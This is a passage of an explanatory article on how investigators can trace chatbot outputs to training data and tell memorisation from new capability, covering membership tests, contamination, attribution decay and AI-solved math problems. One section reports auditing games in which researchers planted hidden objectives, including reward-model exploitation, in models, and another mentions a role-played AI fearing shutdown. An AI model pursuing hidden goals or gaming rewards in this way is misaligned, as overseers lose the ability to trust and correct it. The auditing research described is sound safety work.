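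With 128 reference models, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models of every size trained once on a typical amount of data. When a small model was trained twice on half the data, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74, so repeated texts are probably easier to detect. Someone investigating a commercial chatbot can't train even one comparable reference model, so they should expect to do worse.

### False positives

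An average like the AUC is also a poor guide to how far to trust a positive result. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers should instead report how many training texts a test finds when it hardly ever flags an unseen one. Suppose an investigator checks 10,000 forum posts, of which 100 were in the training data, with a test that detects 20 percent of training texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. The test will flag about 20 posts correctly and 99 wrongly.

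*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that the tests often wrongly flag unseen examples that closely resemble real training examples. A chatbot that trained on a blog's paraphrase of the forum post might therefore seem to have trained on the post itself.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody outside the company can measure the false positive rate for a particular text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this would require training models with the developer's own data and methods, but without the text, to see how often they score this well.

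Comparing a text with invented alternatives doesn't prove that a model was trained on that text. In one example, J.K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list that also contains "Leo Osborne". A developer removes every passage of her books from the training data but keeps the Wikipedia pages about them. The model will still assign a higher probability to the text of the first book with "Harry Potter" in it than with "Leo Osborne". Similarly, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book, which some authors used as evidence in a lawsuit against OpenAI, might come from reviews.

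The tests can also miss texts that the developer used. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, had language models paraphrase training texts, then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the paraphrases. Nine membership tests became much less accurate when the researchers ran them on the original wording. A developer could paraphrase texts to hide their use or to produce more training data.

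### How a difference in dates can fake success

Many of the studies that have reported much higher accuracy compared old training texts with newer unseen ones. WikiMIA, a popular test set, takes its training texts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its unseen texts from pages about events after the start of 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a simple classifier on the words in these pages, without using any language model. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, it identified 94.7 percent of the training texts, compared with 43.2 percent for the best published membership test, which did query a language model. A rule that used only the latest date in a page identified 52.3 percent.

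A method can therefore do well on WikiMIA by telling old pages from new ones. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) checked for this by comparing Wikipedia text that developers had held out of training with Wikipedia text from after 2023. The models had trained on neither, but the membership scores separated the two.

Choosing texts closer together in time reduces the differences between them but doesn't eliminate them. Das and colleagues compared research papers from February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", a model released that month, or a phrase from the template of a conference with a deadline that month. An investigator who compares the forum post with newer posts should first check whether a classifier can tell them apart without using the chatbot. If it can, a difference in the chatbot's scores is weak evidence that the forum post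 was in the training data.

### Controlling the errors in a list of texts

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that selects likely training texts from a list of candidates and limits the average share of wrong selections. The paper was presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

1. Collect n texts that the model cannot have seen, such as private documents. Compute a score, such as perplexity, for these texts and for all m candidates.
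2. Give each candidate a conformal p-value: p = (1 + the number of unseen texts that score as low or lower) / (n + 1).
3. Estimate the share π of candidates that the developer used, and multiply every p-value by 1 − π. Unseen candidates should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while used ones should rarely have values near 1. The density of values near 1 therefore shows roughly how many candidates are unseen.
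4. Sort the results from lowest to highest. Find the largest k for which the k-th value is at most α · k/m, where α is the acceptable share of wrong selections, and select the first k candidates.

Suppose an investigator has 99 unseen posts, and two of them have a perplexity as low as that of the gravity post. Its p-value is (1 + 2) / 100, or 0.03. If the developer had not used the post, and it were otherwise like the unseen ones, a value this low would occur at most 3 percent of the time. With five candidates, a target of α = 0.1 and an estimated π of 0.4, the selection looks like this:

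| Candidate | p-value | After multiplying by 0.6 | Limit (α · k/m) | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Gravity post | 0.03 | 0.018 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Post B | 0.09 | 0.054 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Post C | 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.08 | No |
| Post D | 0.80 | 0.480 | 0.10 | No |

Without the third step, the method would not have selected post B. (Five candidates are far too few to estimate π in practice, and the guarantee holds only for large samples.)

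In a test on WikiMIA with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the method's target was to keep wrong selections to 5 percent. On average, 4.94 percent of its selections were wrong, compared with 13.11 percent for an earlier method. But strict targets make the method miss nearly all the training texts. At a target of 10 percent, it found between 0.5 and 5.9 percent of them, depending on the model and score. It found 86 percent with a larger model, but at a target that allowed half the selections to be wrong.

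The guarantee assumes that the unseen texts used for comparison come from the same distribution as the candidates that the developer did not use. This is easy to arrange in WikiMIA because all the unseen pages are recent. In a real dispute, the candidates may be years old and the texts known to be unseen may all be new, in which case the guarantee would not apply. The guarantee also applies to the list as a whole rather than to each post. If the method selects 100 posts at a target of 10 percent, about ten may be wrong, and the gravity post could be one of them.

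### Marking a text before publication

Authors who plan ahead can get much better evidence. In one method Zhang and colleagues recommend, a news site adds a random nine-digit number to an article before publishing it. Later, someone computes the probability the model assigns to that number and compares it with the probabilities of the other numbers the site could have chosen. If the training data has no connection to the number, the number has at most a 1 percent chance of ranking in the top 1 percent. This avoids the Harry Potter problem as long as nobody copies the number into other texts.

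Another method spreads a statistical mark through the wording of a text. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports detecting training on marked text 73.4 percent of the time, with a false positive rate of 1 percent. The model had 7 billion parameters and a tenth of the data carried the mark, but no single author supplies close to a tenth of a commercial model's pretraining data. Even at these rates, if only one in 100 suspected models had trained on the text, a model that tested positive would have about a 43 percent chance of having trained on it.

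### What word-for-word reproduction proves

Reproduction of a long, distinctive passage is strong evidence even without preparation. If a model that had never seen a passage could guess each token correctly half the time, it would get 50 tokens in a row right about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept such reproduction as proof of training if the passage is long and hard to predict and the prompt did not supply it. A list of the months or a standard software licence would prove little. The investigator also needs the log, because a chatbot with a search tool may have copied the passage from a web page.

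*The New York Times* presented newspaper articles as evidence of this kind in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Song lyrics served as similar evidence in Germany, where a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI's models had memorised lyrics and that this infringed copyright.

Such a match shows that the text was in the training data in some form, but not which copy the developer used. A famous paragraph from a novel could come from the book, a pirated file or quotations on fan pages. If the match runs for several consecutive pages, quotations are a less likely source, and a misprint found in only one edition could identify that edition.

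A partial trace in a model's output can show who supplied training data without showing which work was used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a US case in which the photo agency Getty complained that images made by Stability AI's software contained distorted Getty watermarks. In April 2026, the judge let Getty's trademark claims proceed because the marks could plausibly confuse customers. A distorted watermark is good evidence that the training data contained Getty images, but it doesn't show which photograph influenced the generated image.

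A model's failure to reproduce a text is weak evidence that the developer did not train on it. Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book, but that even the largest models they tested had not memorised most books. Membership scores also do not reliably show which texts a model can reproduce, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two. Courts may not need either kind of evidence when they can get documents. As Ertan and colleagues point out, a 2025 US ruling that Anthropic's training on books was lawful relied entirely on company records and admissions.

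### Fingerprints of another chatbot

A hidden source may be another chatbot, whose favourite words can pass to a model trained on its replies. An investigator can look for this as follows:

1. Give several models the same few thousand prompts and collect their replies.
2. For each model, divide the frequency of every word by its frequency in human writing.
3. Keep, say, the 100 most overused words for each model.
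4. For each pair of models, count the words that appear on both lists and divide by the number that appear on either.

Two lists that share 50 words score 50/150, or 0.33, while two that share 10 score 0.05. Sam Paech, a developer who runs a benchmark for chatbots' writing, used similar word profiles in 2025 to suggest that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Chatbots have recognisable styles. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that year to tell five of them apart, and it was right 97 percent of the time.

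A shared style does not prove that one model trained on the other's replies. Both developers may have bought example dialogues from the same company, or collected web pages full of a third chatbot's writing. As noted earlier, independently trained models can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. Similarity also doesn't show which model learned from the other, so the investigator needs release dates to work out which one could have. Testing a version of the suspected copy from before the other chatbot existed would be a useful control. If that version already overused the same words, it learned the habit somewhere else.

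Even a correct match leads only to another model whose training data is secret. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that training on generated text adds a second layer of unknown sources. The law article *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) argues that several rounds of such training could make the original works practically impossible to trace.

### What access to the data adds

An auditing game can help show how much the missing data matters. One group plants a hidden objective in a model, and others try to discover it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game with a model they had trained to exploit the errors of reward models. Some of its training documents described invented errors, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and the model learned to add chocolate where it did not belong.

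The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model, did not find it.

This result is consistent with data access being valuable, but the fourth team also lacked the weights, and one team may fail for many reasons. To isolate the value of the data, Anthropic would have had to give several teams the weights but not the data. The planted documents also described the reward models' errors in plain words, which makes them easier to find by searching the text. A habit learned from a reward might have no such document in the training data.

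For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. Behaviours planted through invented documents were easier to find than those planted through example conversations. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. So outsiders may still discover a hidden behaviour, though finding it does not reveal what in the training caused it.

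### What disclosure laws reveal

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, developers name large public datasets and describe other sources, including data from users and other models. For scraped websites, most developers have to list the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content scraped. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a high-level summary of the datasets, including their sources or owners and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material.

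Neither law requires disclosure detailed enough to trace an output. In the awakening example, a European summary might show that the developer had scraped the forum, but not whether it had collected the gravity post. If the forum is missing from the list, it could still be among the 90 percent of domains that the list leaves out. The summaries are more useful when they name a public dataset, because the investigator can then search it for the post, though the developer may have filtered the post out before training.

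### When removing a source hardly changes the output

Full disclosure of the training data would not help if the output had no single source. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, argue that this is often true of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing random noise. They looked for the largest change that removing any one source from the training data could make to a generated image. This change shrank as the training set grew, an effect they call attribution decay.

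Retraining a model once for every source would have taken too long, so the researchers built each model from separately trained components and averaged the components' predictions. To remove a source, they switched off every component that had trained on it. This works if each source goes to the same number of components and no two sources share the same set. For example, four components (A, B, C and D) with two per source give six possible sets, enough for six sources. Switching off A and B removes the source assigned to both, but every other source still has C or D. Twenty components with ten per source could cover 184,756 sources.

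Dai and Gifford built 24 such models with between 256 and 162,770 training images. They generated images, then generated them again from the same random noise with one source removed. A source was usually a single image, but in six models it was every picture of one person, and in two it was all the work of one artist. The decay appeared with all three kinds of source. For example, removing Robert Campin's works from a training set of 1,336 artworks changed an image that resembled one of his paintings, but removing Thomas Jones's works from a set of 50,000 hardly changed an image that resembled one of his.

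The effect still shrank as the dataset grew when the researchers divided their data into 96 groups, so that each removal took about 1 percent. The decay was therefore not simply due to each removal taking a smaller share of a larger dataset. The researchers also retrained 1,280 ordinary models with one image left out of each and found the same decay, but they tested only small pictures of handwritten digits and at most 1,024 training images. The evidence for larger datasets depends on the special design.

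Removing a source usually changed the outputs slightly, though press coverage often said that they did not change at all. In a test with pure black-and-white digits, where an exact match was possible, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed identical whichever source the researchers removed.

The study also tested whether resemblance shows which training image caused an output. The researchers found the training image most similar to each output, removed it, and generated the output again. If the new output was still most similar to the removed image, that image could not have been the cause. Such false attributions became more common as the training set grew. A close match in a large dataset may therefore be one of many examples that could have led to the same output.

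### Objections to attribution decay

Removing a file does not remove everything that a model could learn from it. Writing for the trade blog Kaptur, Paul Melcher points out that a famous work survives in a large dataset as reproductions, crops and descriptions. In Yavuz (2026), *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Dai accepts that a model could still imitate a David Hockney painting from parodies and other traces after a developer had removed the original. Duplicate texts pose the same problem. Dai and Gifford say that their results do not rule out attribution to larger groups of data.

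Commercial image models train on up to about a billion images, some 6,000 times as many as the largest model in the study. If the trend continues, any single image matters even less in those models. This is a guess, because commercial models also differ in design and in how many duplicates their training data contains.

Memorised outputs are an exception at any scale. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work in which commercial-scale models produced near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs. At that rate, a service that generates ten million images a day would produce about ten near-copies daily, each of which might well be traceable to its source.

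Dai and Gifford also suggest that unattributable outputs could refute "access", one of the elements of copyright infringement. This seems doubtful, because access means the defendant had an opportunity to copy the work, and training records can prove that directly. Yavuz notes that a company could also be liable for the training itself, regardless of the outcome for any particular image.

### Does the same happen with text?

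MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) leaves open whether attribution decay also occurs in language models, though Dai and Gifford suspect it does. They think redundant data causes the decay, since many images teach a model the same features, and text is redundant too. Rosser and Lee's experiments suggest the same, because removing a tenth or even a quarter of the fine-tuning examples mostly did not weaken a chatbot's habits. But they removed groups of examples and measured general habits, whereas Dai and Gifford removed single sources and measured individual outputs.

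A direct test on text would have to compare probabilities rather than single replies. If removing a document gave each token a 0.1 percent chance of changing, even with the same random draws, a ten-token sentence would stay identical 99 percent of the time. A 2,000-token reply would stay identical only 14 percent of the time, even though the document had little effect on each token.

If redundancy is the cause, some sentences should depend on a single source more than others. "Gravity is memory seen from outside" might still depend on the forum post if nothing else in the training data resembles it. "I am awake" could draw on thousands of novels, and removing any one of them would probably make no measurable difference.

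## Telling imitation from new capability

A reply that matches no single source may still contain nothing new. Chatbots constantly write sentences that nobody has written before, but most of these sentences rearrange familiar ideas. The chatbot in the awakening example could have done several different things to produce the new theory, and someone should find out which before the user sends it to a physics journal.

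### Four cases

| Case | What the model does | Example | What would support this reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing text | Repeats an answer from its training data | Writes out a textbook proof | A long match with a document, or failure when the numbers change |
| Playing a role | Writes what a certain character would say | "I am awake", after 200 turns about awakening | The claim changes when the context calls for another character |
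| Recombining known methods | Applies familiar steps to a case that no document covers | Solves an equation that nobody has written down before | Success on many altered versions of a problem |
| Solving what no source solves | Reaches a correct result that nobody had reached | Settles an open conjecture | A verified result and no earlier solution |

Imitation, recitation and new capability overlap. A chatbot can play a brilliant physicist while reciting a textbook, and its proof of an open conjecture may consist entirely of known methods in a new order, as many human proofs do. An investigator can check the literature for an earlier solution, but judging how new the ideas are requires an expert and often a lot of time.

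### The role-play account

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argue that we should think of a chatbot as playing a character. They compare it to the game of twenty questions. A human host thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a chatbot may not have settled on one. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its earlier answers, and it may name a different one if the player regenerates the reply. In the same way, many characters fit the opening messages of a conversation, and each new message rules some out. After 200 turns about awakening, most of the characters that still fit are machines that wake up.

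Regenerating replies can also help explain a false statement. An error the model has learned should appear in most of the new replies, whereas details it is making up should vary.

Critics object to the comparison with an actor because someone who plays Hamlet has beliefs separate from Hamlet's, while nobody has identified a second set of beliefs behind a chatbot's assistant character. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2025 that a well-trained model realises this character instead of pretending to be it. The role-play account can also explain too much, because almost any output is something that some character would write. Shanahan and his co-authors point out that a role can have real effects. A chatbot playing a machine that fears being shut down could do damage if it controls the right tools.

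The account is most useful when it makes a testable prediction. For example, it predicts that "I am awake" will become rarer when the context calls for a different character, and an investigator can test this by rerunning the conversation with the context changed. It can also explain the confident tone of the new theory. It can't explain a correct result, because imitating Einstein isn't enough to get the equations right.

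### Checking whether the model has seen the test

Developers usually support claims of ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. If the training data included the questions or answers, a problem called contamination, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. If the training data is open, researchers can search it for the questions using a tool like OLMoTrace. If it is closed, they can give the model the beginning of a question and see whether it completes the rest.

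*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu et al., 2025) tested models for memorization by giving them the first 60 percent of each question in MATH-500, a popular set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest of the text exactly for 54.6 percent of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8 percent. Qwen's rate fell to zero on a set of problems published after the model. This is good evidence that Qwen had trained on many of the MATH-500 questions. It doesn't show that Qwen couldn't have solved them without that training, and the test would miss a paraphrased copy of a leaked question.

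Benchmark makers can plan for the problem by keeping some questions secret. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems built by the research institute Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has access to the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 questions used for testing in the hardest tier, while Epoch holds back the other 20. If an OpenAI model did much better on the 28, the investigator should compare it with models from companies that never had access. If those models also did better on the 28, those questions are probably easier.

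### Changing the problem

Another test changes a known problem so that the old answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 24, when asked how many ways four people can stand in a line. With five people, the same method works and the answer is 120. With four people around a table, where only their relative positions count, the method has to change and the answer is 6. A model that answers 24 for the table has probably treated the question as the old problem.

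In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang and colleagues made both kinds of change to 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. When the original method no longer worked, accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and by 12.9 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Part of this drop must come from the changed problems being harder. The errors are more informative, because in some of them the models applied the original method without checking whether it still worked. The figures describe an early generation of reasoning models, but anyone can repeat the test on newer ones.

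A model that passes may have learned a general method, or it may have seen many variations of the same problem. Passing therefore shows that the model isn't repeating one stored answer, but gives little evidence of how far its ability extends.

### Using problems newer than the training data

A model cannot have memorised a solution that did not exist when its training ended. Competitions are a convenient source of new problems, since organisers write them every year. But a new problem can closely resemble an old one. In 2025, researchers found that at least one question in that year's AIME, an American school competition, had a close match online from years before.

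The First Proof project avoids most of this risk by asking mathematicians for problems from their own research that they have solved but never published. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes the project's second round, in which the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems. Thirty experts reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Since no document contained these proofs, the systems cannot have recited them. They could still have recombined published methods, as researchers do with most problems that turn out to have short proofs.

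### Removing examples and retraining

Researchers who control a model's training can remove every example of something from the data, train the model on the rest, and test whether it learns the thing anyway. This method, called filtered training, suits grammar because a program can find most examples of a construction by its structure.

In 2024, Patil and colleagues removed a range of constructions from a Wikipedia corpus. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of removing all sentences whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, like "the keys to the cabinet". Models trained on the filtered corpus were only slightly worse at judging which sentences were grammatical. They must therefore have generalised from indirect evidence, meaning sentences that lack the construction but contain clues to how it works.

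*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) took the opposite approach, testing models on invented words that the researchers had inserted into the training text, and got a worse result. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the models learned from direct examples, such as an invented name followed by "loves herself", but failed to generalise when other words separated the two. Sindlinger and colleagues wonder whether the apparent generalisation in filtered models came partly from words that still happened to occur near each other.

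In the study's own filtered models, accuracy fell to about chance or below for three of four constructions, including reflexives. But a model that has never seen "himself" can hardly work out its grammar, so the failure on reflexives is weak evidence about generalisation. The result depends on how much of the surrounding evidence the filter removes.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tried to find out what that evidence is:

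1. They trained five models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia.
2. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used influence functions to score how much every training sentence supported the model's preference for correct sentences over incorrect ones.
3. They set aside the direct examples with handwritten rules and took the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5 percent of the corpus.
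4. They removed those sentences, retrained from the same starting weights with the data in the same order, and tested the new model on pairs that had played no part in the scoring.
5. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

The scoring in step 2 used the loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. The loss is 0.69 for a pair with a margin of 0 and 0.05 for a pair with a margin of 3, so the scores depend mostly on pairs where the model was unsure.

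Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for every phenomenon and model. Averaged over the five models, the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across phenomena, with a median of about 12. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with only 0.3 when another phenomenon's evidence was removed.

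The removed sentences often shared part of the construction. In one test pair, "patients who can sell some couch" investigated either "themselves" or "itself". One influential sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the reflexive but no clause inside the subject. Across 11 phenomena where the researchers could measure this, the influential sentences met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random ones. Shared vocabulary mattered less, since removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest did less damage even though they had more words in common with the test pairs.

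In the five phenomena with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 of them also lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence. This doesn't show that direct examples are less useful, because Dai and colleagues chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their influence, and many direct examples remained in the data. Accuracy also fell furthest for phenomena that the models had barely learned, so some of the losses may reflect fragile patterns tied to the test's sentence templates. The handwritten rules may also have missed some direct examples, and nobody checked a sample by hand.

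The study supports a modest form of generalisation, in which a model pieces together a rule from sentences that each show part of it. To find out how much the models could do without direct examples, Dai and colleagues would have had to remove both kinds of evidence at once. Their experiments already took 270 trained models and about 5,700 GPU hours, so nobody will soon test a frontier model's knowledge of physics in the same way.

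### Procedures instead of stored answers

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues looked for a similar difference between recall and reasoning. They estimated how a sample of five million pretraining documents influenced two models' answers to factual questions and simple math questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

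Documents that influenced a model's answer to one slope question tended to influence its answers to other slope questions with different numbers. If the models had memorised the answers, these questions should have depended on different documents. Many of the shared documents explained the procedure in words or contained code that carried it out. The factual questions had little such overlap. Their answers also appeared fairly often in the most influential documents, while the answers to the mathematical questions almost never did. The models relied less on any single document when they reasoned than when they answered factual questions.

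This fits the recombination case well, but the evidence is indirect. The sample may have left out documents that contained the answers, and the researchers did not retrain a model without the influential documents. Their questions were also much simpler than those that current models solve. Still, the result suggests that when a chatbot derives something correctly, the useful sources for an investigator are pages that teach the method, and there may be thousands of them.

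### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Modern reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Does this training give them new abilities, or does it make them use existing ones more reliably? Researchers usually compare models before and after it by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

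pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model can solve more problems when it gets a second attempt. In an early test by Epoch AI, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both, for a pass@2 of 17 percent.

Now suppose a test has only two problems, and reinforcement learning makes a model much better at problem A but stops it from ever solving problem B:

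| Model | Success on A | Success on B | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20% | 2% | 11% | 49% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as good on a single attempt, but from the ninth attempt on, the original model is ahead.

Yue and colleagues reported this kind of crossing in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but base models overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and narrowed the range of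 problems they could solve. Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, however, widened that range.

One reply is that a large k rewards lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64 percent chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. When Wen and colleagues counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, the trained models kept their lead in many of the comparisons. *ProRL* (2025), from a team at Nvidia, reported that with longer training a small model learned to solve some puzzles that its base model never solved, however many attempts it was given. Yuan and colleagues taught a model simple text operations and rewarded it for combining two of them, after which it could also handle longer combinations.

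Contamination affects this dispute too. Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its MATH-500 score by about 21 points. A random reward cannot teach mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model already had. When Wu and colleagues used newly generated arithmetic problems instead, only correct rewards reliably improved performance.

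Pass@k can't settle in principle whether training added a new capability, because the softmax gives every token some probability, so a base model with unlimited attempts would eventually write every possible proof. But if a proof is 1,000 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of one half, it would need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts. Training that raises the chance of success to one in ten has, for a user's practical purposes, added an ability. The results of Yue and colleagues do show that some gains come from making the model more likely to produce answers the base model could already reach in a practical number of attempts. An investigator can check for this by sampling the earlier checkpoint a few hundred times.

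### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A related dispute concerns abilities that are absent in small models but appear abruptly in larger ones, which Wei and colleagues called emergent in 2022. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jump often comes from how researchers score the answers.

Suppose a calculation has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p. If only completely correct answers count, the model's expected score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 50 to 80, 90 and 99 percent, the score rises from 0.1 to 11, 35 and 90 percent. The score can therefore stay close to zero for a long time while the skill improves steadily. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that more than 92 percent of the apparent cases of sudden new ability in a large collection of tasks occurred with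 just two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for nearly correct answers.

The explanation doesn't cover every case. In 2024, Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even when the score gave partial credit. Sometimes only a complete answer is useful. A proof that is 99 percent correct may prove nothing, so when a model begins to produce complete proofs, that is a real change even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. A jump in a score is therefore poor evidence about what happened inside the model, and an investigator should plot the probability of the correct answer across checkpoints before calling an ability new.

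### Open mathematical problems

The strongest current test, FrontierMath Erdős, uses problems that nobody had solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of questions, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Many are obscure, and Bloom had criticised their use as a measure of AI progress because some had been solved with small changes to well-known techniques. For the test, he chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives his rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

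A model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It works without internet access, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models with one attempt at each problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. It proved one of those three in one of three attempts. Its estimated pass@2 on that problem is 67 percent, because two of the three possible pairs of attempts include the successful one.

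These results are hard to explain as reproduction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the problems as solved by 29 October, counting solutions from any source, and no tested model had a published training cutoff later than June. Astra's arguments also varied between attempts. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom sorted its six disproofs of one conjecture into three distinct arguments, and its four proofs of another into three. A model reproducing one hidden source would more likely have given the same argument each time.

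Whether the proofs contain new ideas is another matter. One of them settles the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, which concerns graphs, or sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. A tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture states that a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices. Astra's proof runs roughly like this:

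1. Put all n vertices in some order, and pick a later vertex that shares an edge with the first one. If the graph has m edges, there are 2m(n − 1)! ways to do this.
2. Show by induction on the size of the tree that this number is at most C + (k − 2)n!, where C counts the cases in which the vertices up to the chosen one contain the tree, with the first vertex as its root.
3. If the graph does not contain the tree, C is zero. Then 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, so m is at most (k − 2)n/2.

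The proof uses two standard tools, counting one thing in two ways and arguing by induction, but the way it arranges them is apparently new. So one output can be both a recombination of known methods and a solution that no source contained. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant", and caution that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

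An earlier solution may also exist where nobody looked. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Bloom immediately pointed out that GPT-5 had found published solutions that his website did not yet list. To find such solutions, an investigator can search for the statement under other names and in other fields, look for stronger theorems that imply it, and ask specialists. In Epoch's tests, the models could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. An investigator can check the log to see which of these papers a model opened before it found a proof, though not what the model remembered from training.

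### What a verified proof leaves open

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within 24 hours because of errors. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for work at this level. About 42 percent of the results came with complete Lean proofs. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the rest to prove correct or fixable, though some may contain serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

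Even a valid Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this is easier for some results than for others. One manuscript claims the first strip free of zeros for the Riemann zeta function, which is used to study prime numbers, and its formal statement takes only nine lines. The Lean proof can also differ from the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen compared the two for OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and found that the Lean code did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but someone who studied the paper to see how the model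 had reasoned would have been reading a different proof from the one in the code.

Verification also can't show where an idea came from. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports more mildly that an academic suggested the model may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies it. The log of the model's context and a record of its training data could settle the question, but a search of published literature could not, because the supposed source was never published.

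OpenAI's release included prompts for only ten of the proofs. Leech and colleagues estimated that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and solved roughly 9 percent of them. Without the failed attempts and the remaining prompts, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem the model can solve or how much people helped it.

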